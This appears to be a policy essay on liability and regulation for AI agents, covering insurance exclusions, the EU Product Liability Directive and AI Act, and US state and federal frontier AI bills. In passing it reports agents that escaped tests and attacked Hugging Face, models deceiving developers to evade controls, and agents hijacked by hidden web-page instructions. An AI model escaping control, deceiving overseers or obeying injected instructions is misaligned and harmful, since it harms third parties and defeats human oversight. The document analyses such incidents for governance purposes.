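Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI-related claims. In 2025 the American insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to policies for directors and officers, for professional errors and omissions, and for people who manage others' money. It rules out claims over almost any use or development of AI, and claims over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

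In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording much of the American insurance industry uses, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available for general liability policies. These policies cover businesses against claims for injury and property damage. The broadest exclusion covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to harm from a company's products or finished work.

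The definition in these forms, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including code. Nearly all current agents would meet it because they run on language models. It is less certain that a wrong payment "arises out of" generative AI when ordinary software carried out the transfer, and no leading case has settled how to read such exclusions.

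For the $4,000 errors in the worked example, Berkley's exclusion could matter more than Verisk's, because a general liability policy wouldn't normally cover a purely financial loss, whereas an errors and omissions policy might. Jones Day (2026) lists several types of insurance that may still cover AI losses, including cyber, property, and technology errors and omissions.

Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's AI exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly add some version of an AI exclusion to most types of policy. She also thinks some will cover the risk for an extra premium.

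A few insurers already cover losses caused by AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. But according to the law firm Fenwick, insurers have so far excluded AI risks more often than they have offered new cover for them.

Insurers have little experience to base their prices on. The broker Gallagher counted almost eleven times as many AI lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, but the largest categories it listed were patent and copyright claims. Those cases are of little use for estimating how often an agent sends money to the wrong account, or how many agents might do so on the same day.

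## The European dispute over liability and the reach of the AI Act

Judge Conway had to decide whether the Character.AI app was a product because American law doesn't settle the question. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lists software as a product alongside electricity and raw materials. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

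The Directive does not cover most financial losses, and it gives manufacturers a defence if they never put the product on the market. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) disagree about whether to fill these gaps with a new liability law or rely on the AI Act, which regulates safety and punishes breaches with fines.

### Who counts as an agent's manufacturer

The Directive treats a company as an agent's manufacturer if it develops the agent or sells somebody else's under its own brand. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that recital 13, in the Directive's explanatory introduction, treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The same recital covers software that customers use over the internet, which is how most people use agents.

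The developer of the underlying model may also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can then claim the whole loss from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can instead sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A company that substantially modifies an agent without the manufacturer's consent and then puts the new version on the market counts as that version's manufacturer.

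The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist can therefore share a model without becoming liable under the Directive, but a company that sells an agent containing the model is liable if a defect in the model makes the agent unsafe.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older products. Suppliers update agents constantly, so courts may have to decide when an update turns an old agent into a new product.

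### A hospital stay and an expensive ticket

In the earlier office lunch example, Company X's agent reported a guest's peanut allergy as a nut allergy, and the guest ended up in hospital. Under the Directive, he could claim his medical costs and lost wages from X without proving that X was careless.

He would still have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order X to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

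- X fails to disclose that evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The agent obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Ordering peanuts for a guest with a peanut allergy looks like an obvious malfunction. If it is one, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the injury is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes the defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely. X can try to rebut all these presumptions.

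The disclosure rule has a weakness, because it covers only evidence that X has. If X never logged what its agent told the caterer's agent, X may have nothing to hand over, and a court might not presume a defect from its failure to do so.

X couldn't reduce what it owes the guest by blaming the office manager who approved the menu, since a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. X couldn't rely on its terms of service either. It would have a defence if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That time includes both the release date and the period afterwards in which X controls the agent and can update it.

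The user whose agent bought a $900 ticket on a $500 budget would have no claim under the Directive, even if the agent was defective. Article 6 covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these, as the guest's lost wages do. The user would have to rely on his contract or on national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this gap in the Directive with JPMorgan Chase's October warning to customers who use agents.

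Article 6 also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim, but a shop that loses its customer list can't. Only individuals have a right to compensation, so the Directive would not help a company like Hugging Face either.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the Commission designed it to work with member states' fault-based rules. It would have left each country's definition of fault largely alone and helped victims with evidence and causation.

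| | Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must establish | A defect that caused the harm | Fault that caused the harm |
| Who can claim | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Losses | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Any loss that national law compensates |
| Disclosure of evidence | For any product | For high-risk AI systems |
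| Help with causation | Presumptions about the defect and its effects | A presumption that the defendant's fault influenced what the AI did |

The main attraction was the wider range of losses covered. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* gives discrimination as an example of an AI risk that product liability leaves out. Someone wrongly rejected by hiring software has usually suffered no injury or property damage.

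The 2022 proposal could also have helped the victims of the firm that skipped a check on its agents. Without it, they might all lose, because each could show only a 40% chance that the check would have helped her. Under the proposal, a victim would have had to prove the firm's fault, show that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's output, and prove that the output caused her loss. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the firm proved otherwise.

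But an agent that pays invoices usually isn't a high-risk system. For systems that aren't high-risk, the proposal gave no right to disclosure, and it allowed the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The firm might also have rebutted the presumption by citing the 60% chance that the check would have made no difference. The proposal would therefore have helped victims of everyday agents less than some of its supporters imply.

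Two studies for the European Parliament went further and recommended strict liability. Agence Europe reports that the first, published in September 2024, recommended including it in the proposal. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports that the second, from July 2025, found both directives insufficient and called for a separate regime for high-risk AI.

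### Why the Commission withdrew it

By the time of the second study, the Commission had already announced that it would drop the proposal. In its February 2025 work programme, it cited "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Critics called the decision a "strategic mistake", while industry stakeholders said it could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation".

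Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, defended the decision in Parliament on 22 October 2026. "There was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward," he said, referring to the body in which national governments vote on EU laws. He also pointed to the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive as laws that already deal with parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

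The proposal was stuck because the Council was reluctant, but the Commission could have revised it instead of withdrawing it. The MEPs Axel Voss, a German conservative, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked for an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, which suggests that the Commission had its own reasons for it.

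Parliament was also divided. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish MEP drafting the internal market committee's opinion, strongly opposed keeping the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*. In December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

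Voss had argued that the directive would help businesses as well as victims. In Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss complains of "27 different liability laws" and suggests combining them. That overstates what the 2022 text would have done, because it set minimum rules and let countries keep laws more favourable to claimants. Companies would still have faced 27 laws, though with smaller differences in the rules on proof.

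### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Some of its duties depend on what a system is used for. Article 14, for example, requires human oversight for high-risk uses. Other duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which most agents run on. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, evaluate the models, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. A flight-booking agent may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules while the developer of its model still has duties under the Act.

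The Act's requirements before a model's release are less clear. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a laboratory by accident doesn't obviously fit that definition.

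The Commission says the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports this answer along with doubts from legal experts. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to unreleased models. He describes the Act as product legislation that relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

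The Commission's reading is convincing for models that developers later release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. The Act must therefore have some effect during testing, before a model is released.

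Gori's doubt applies more strongly to a prototype that the developer never plans to release, such as the more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The regulator would have a simpler case over the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU by July.

A similar problem affects product liability. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and destroys the private files of a woman in Lisbon. Under Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive, the developer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. She could argue that the developer put the agent into service by using it, but the Directive defines putting into service as first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Gori asks whether a company should be able to say that it didn't want the escape, or whether authorities should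 examine what it did to prevent one.

She might still sue for carelessness under national fault-based law, which applies whether or not a company has released anything. But she would have to prove what happened inside a laboratory on another continent without being able to rely on the Directive.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission can now investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it recalled. Detailed rules for evaluating models and conducting cases that could lead to fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's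 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

About three weeks after gaining these powers, the Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information, covering security, testing by outsiders and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes.

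OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their testing incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss the loss of control over models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would directly test the research exclusion. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

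Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of a fine so far is weak evidence about whether the Act works. The AI Office's resources are a better reason for concern. In June only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Virkkunen has promised more capacity for evaluating models, but not until 2027.

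Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that restricting a model is always enough. He told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down that model and moved to another. Pandit suggests measures such as cutting a developer's models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the safety problem. This would suit the testing incidents better than a recall, since a company can't recall a prototype it never released.

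### The argument among European politicians

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her claim is persuasive regarding the Commission's power to fine and restrict models that are on the market. For models under test, it depends on a disputed reading of the Act. It also does not address compensation.

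Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, also opposes new rules, mainly because she thinks they would hold European developers back. She said in the October debate that Socialists and Greens were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while American and Chinese companies pulled ahead. She considers the AI Act a full rulebook already. Stanciuc points out that parts of it are not yet in force, and Kokalari led Parliament's work on the law that postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

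Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, replied that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. The comparison fits agents that companies sell, but the Product Liability Directive is about to treat those much like chargers. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which is closer to a charger that explodes in the factory and burns down the building next door. Her proposal fits that case better, because she wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

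The centre-right is divided. Voss sits in the same political group as Kokalari, but in the October debate he called for liability requirements, compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market, and international inspections like those of nuclear sites. He has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act. Benifei agrees that the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support, though he thinks it already has sufficient legal powers over models on the EU market.

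The Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, puts more emphasis on enforcement. Its head of European policy, Risto Uuk, has written that requests for information are a necessary start but not enough to enforce the Act. He also told Jahangir (2026), in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the incidents had led several MEPs to see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses not fully protected from big companies' experiments.

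### Whether fines can replace compensation

Benifei objects to relying on the AI Act mainly because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed. Suppose a developer has annual sales of €20 billion, and a fault in its model causes agents to send €2,000 from each of 10,000 people to strangers, a total loss of €20 million. The Act allows a fine of up to 3% of annual sales, here €600 million, or 30 times the loss. That should deter the developer, but none of the fine would go to the victims. If the developer had met all its duties under the Act, it would not be fined at all, even though the victims lost the same amount.

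Defenders of present law can answer that preventing harm is better than paying for it. They are right that liability alone would be a poor safety policy, because some victims never learn which agent harmed them and others lose too little to justify a lawsuit. A regulator can act on a dangerous model before anyone is hurt, even when the possible damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

These are good reasons to have fines and safety duties, but they don't show that such measures are enough for victims. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that misuses personal data can face both a fine and compensation claims from the people it harmed. The AI Act gives people harmed by AI no comparable right to compensation. They can still sue under national law, as Baker McKenzie notes, but they may have to prove fault with evidence that only the company holds.

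The AI Act can sometimes help a victim indirectly, because a regulator's finding that a product broke a safety rule could trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect. But she must have suffered a loss that the Directive covers, and a court would have to accept that the rule was meant to protect her. The high-risk duties look most like ordinary product safety rules, but they have been postponed, so they can't help her yet.

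Kokalari's concern about cost is a stronger argument against a broad new law than against a narrow one. European developers already face claims under national law and will soon face the Product Liability Directive. A narrow law could give people with financial losses, victims of discrimination and harmed businesses the right to see a company's records, and let courts presume causation when the company was at fault. The same rules could cover harm from models still being tested. Careless companies would pay more because victims could prove fault more often, while careful ones would pay little more than they do now, apart from the cost of keeping records and defending claims.

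## The American dispute over who sets the rules for developers

The European Commission can fine a developer or have its model recalled. Congress has given no American agency similar powers over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models are instead subject to a few state laws, while the administration uses voluntary testing and export controls. Several members of Congress now want a federal regulator, but they disagree about how much power it should have and whether the states should keep theirs.

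### What California, New York and Illinois require

State legislators at first concentrated on liability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have exposed developers to lawsuits over very large harms. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted emphasis from liability to transparency. These bills ask developers to publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks and secure their models.

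| State | Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

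The details for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any state.

The duties in New York's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of their revenue, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. The New York law is therefore more likely to influence developers through publicity than through fines.

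The reporting duties also have a gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or loss of property, although they cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A developer might not have to report an agent that escapes from a test and reads another company's files.

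### Voluntary testing and export controls

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and that disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

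Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so they are an awkward way to decide whether a model is safe. The Information reported in November that the administration also refuses to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass or whether officials treat every company alike.

The administration has since made further demands without new legislation. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force did not say what would happen to developers that failed to comply. It has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin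 and Ford, 2026), a comparison of the main federal bills in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

### Four proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward two of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act on oversight of developers and the draft CLAIM Act on lawsuits against them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

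FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department, and none is law. The table is based mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government could block dangerous models | Developers would need approval before release | The Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models |
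| Testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| An agent's unintended acts | Trahan addresses them in the CLAIM draft | The comparison mentions no liability rule | Developers would be liable to third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

When a regulator can step in matters as much as its power to block. A requirement for approval before release might not have applied to the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, which was unreleased. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release. That could have covered the prototype, if running it in a security exercise counts as deployment.

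SAFE also has the most demanding standards, because models would have to meet safety requirements set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says that SAFE would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

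### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

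The two figures attracted much of the attention, but they also appear in California's law, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), uses them to define catastrophic risk. They exclude most of the harms that agents cause in everyday use. If a faulty agent sent $2,000 from each victim's account to strangers, the total would pass $1 billion only with more than 500,000 victims.

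A more important difference is the word "imminent". The July FRONTIER text refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". A model that might help someone build a weapon within the next three years could pose a material risk today, but a judge might not call that risk imminent.

Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

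A judge who had just heard evidence that 50 people might die would hardly ignore it, so the omission may matter less than Calvin suggests. His more serious objection is that no other agency or official could suspend a model, and that state legislatures and courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks a court order restricting a frontier model would probably be harder to get than it is now. That wording might also limit the orders available in cases like California's suit against OpenAI, if a court thought those orders rested on catastrophic risk.

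Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving judges. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market using export controls, which don't require the department to convince a court first. An administration with unchecked power to block models could use it to punish a company it disliked. Hashim accepts that the executive branch has treated Anthropic capriciously, but he thinks the company has protected itself at the expense of public safety.

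Senate negotiators have discussed a plan under which the government could block a model first and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September on the talks, which involved the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

A model stays available while the judge decides if the government has to sue to block it, but not if the government can block it first and leave the developer to sue. Suppose the case takes six weeks, during which the model would earn its developer $100 million. Counting only money, blocking first is cheaper than waiting for the ruling only if the chance of a $1 billion disaster in those weeks is above 10%. Nobody can estimate that chance reliably, and a disaster could cost far more than $1 billion, which favours letting the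 government act first, with a quick hearing afterwards.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also finds some of the draft's provisions better than those in the July FRONTIER Act, including the ones on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

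### Government testers or private auditors

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the developers they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects auditors in such a market to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

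Supporters of private auditing think competition can improve audits. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, favours a "competitive market of independent verifiers" whom the law holds accountable for real-world outcomes. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. But a customer can't easily tell a careful audit from a lenient one, and a disaster that would expose the difference may never happen, or may happen only once. Competition is therefore unlikely to reward careful auditors unless someone else checks their work, which is a good reason to license auditors.

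Government testing avoids the commercial pressure but requires enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal regulation, argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. It also warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can keep up with every release.

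In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also argued that the law should require truly independent monitors inside every company, and called them one of the most promising ideas. Independence depends partly on access, and an auditor with a legal right to the records would not have to accept limits like those OpenAI set for the METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack.

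### Liability for acts that nobody intended

Trahan released the CLAIM draft on 7 October. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and they could seek damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

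SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant. If the final text doesn't require proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would not have to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack. The user whose agent bought a $900 ticket would gain nothing, because he is a customer, not a third party.

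In another bill, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose criminal and civil liability for both the developers and the operators of agents involved in hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

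The administration says it wants developers to pay too, but under existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability rules more effective than new regulation. Legal experts told her that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it is unsettled whether companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Bessent's argument would be stronger if Congress first clarified the law, because developers can't respond sensibly to the threat of a lawsuit if they have no idea what a court would expect of them.

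Others would protect developers from some claims. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid imposing open-ended liability. In 2025 Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower protection. According to PYMNTS, developers would be immune from claims over professionals' use of their products only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. A doctor, for example, could then judge when to trust the product and would be responsible for using it badly.

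A law could in principle shield developers from liability for misuse and still hold them liable for unintended acts, because a person who misuses an agent intends the result. The two rules would conflict when a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent obeys them. The developer could blame the criminal, while the victim could argue that neither the agent's user nor its developer intended what it did. The law would have to specify which rule applies to hijacked agents, since victims will rarely find the criminal.

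### Open-weight developers and modified copies

The same problem is harder for developers of open-weight models. Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because open-source developers might have had to answer for what other people did with their models.

In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a summary of a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model. Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt.

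All the frontier developers involved would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could recover full damages from any one of them. Suppose company A releases a model, company B removes its safeguards, and the altered model causes $10 billion of damage. A court attributes 30% of the harm to A and 70% to B. The victims can collect all $10 billion from A, which must then try to recover $7 billion from B. If B is bankrupt, A also pays B's share.

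Limiting liability to foreseeable harm would protect A less than it seems to, because developers know that people strip safeguards from open models, and a court could easily find the removal foreseeable. Developers therefore have a good reason to test models without their safeguards before release, but some may also decide to keep the weights private. Capping A's share and covering the rest with insurance or public money would give them less reason to do so while still compensating victims.

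### Whether state law survives

In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a draft federal law that would have overridden, or preempted, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

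The two sponsors then introduced a narrower bill, the original FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented it as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, explained that it would override new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The Senate negotiators and Anthropic also wanted to override some state laws.

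By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Trahan may have lost some Republican support as a result, since Obernolte has not formally joined her revised bill.

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't comply with 50 different laws. So far the differences are manageable. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and one audit might satisfy several states. The argument would be stronger if two states made demands that no company could meet at once, such as opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

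Preemption is also riskier when technology changes quickly. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so if the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

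The administration's position also involves some tension, because most American liability law is state law. California's AB 316, for example, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. To discipline developers through existing liability law, the White House needs the states to keep much of their power over AI.

### What developers ask for, and the pace of development

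OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have now called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. Their call is compatible with all three bills because it leaves open whether the government or the industry should write the standards.

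In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories stopped short of asking for a pause.

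George Whitesides, a Democratic representative from California, is backing a bill that responds to the statement by having CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors. SAFE goes much further and would let CAISI order companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the resources they put into new models, and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

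A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which explains why employees would ask a government to act. A national limit removes that problem among American companies but not between countries, so the statement's emphasis on an international effort is sensible. The 18-month delay in SAFE is harder to defend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might become able to improve itself without human help as early as next year, which could be before the limits take effect.

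### The September letter to the Senate

On 16 September, while Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. The other organisations included AI safety groups, such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator.

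The letter set out the minimum that the signatories would accept in a federal law:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a floor and leave states free to go further.

It also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand because it has no binding safety standards. SAFE comes closest to meeting all three.

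The letter doesn't mention liability or compensation. The signatories may have thought that prevention was more urgent, or that such a broad coalition could agree on it more easily. They didn't necessarily oppose liability, since one of them, the Future of Life Institute, had published its strict liability bill two months before signing. But a law that met every demand in the letter might still not make it easier for Hugging Face to recover its costs.

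### Disputes that evidence could settle, and disputes about power

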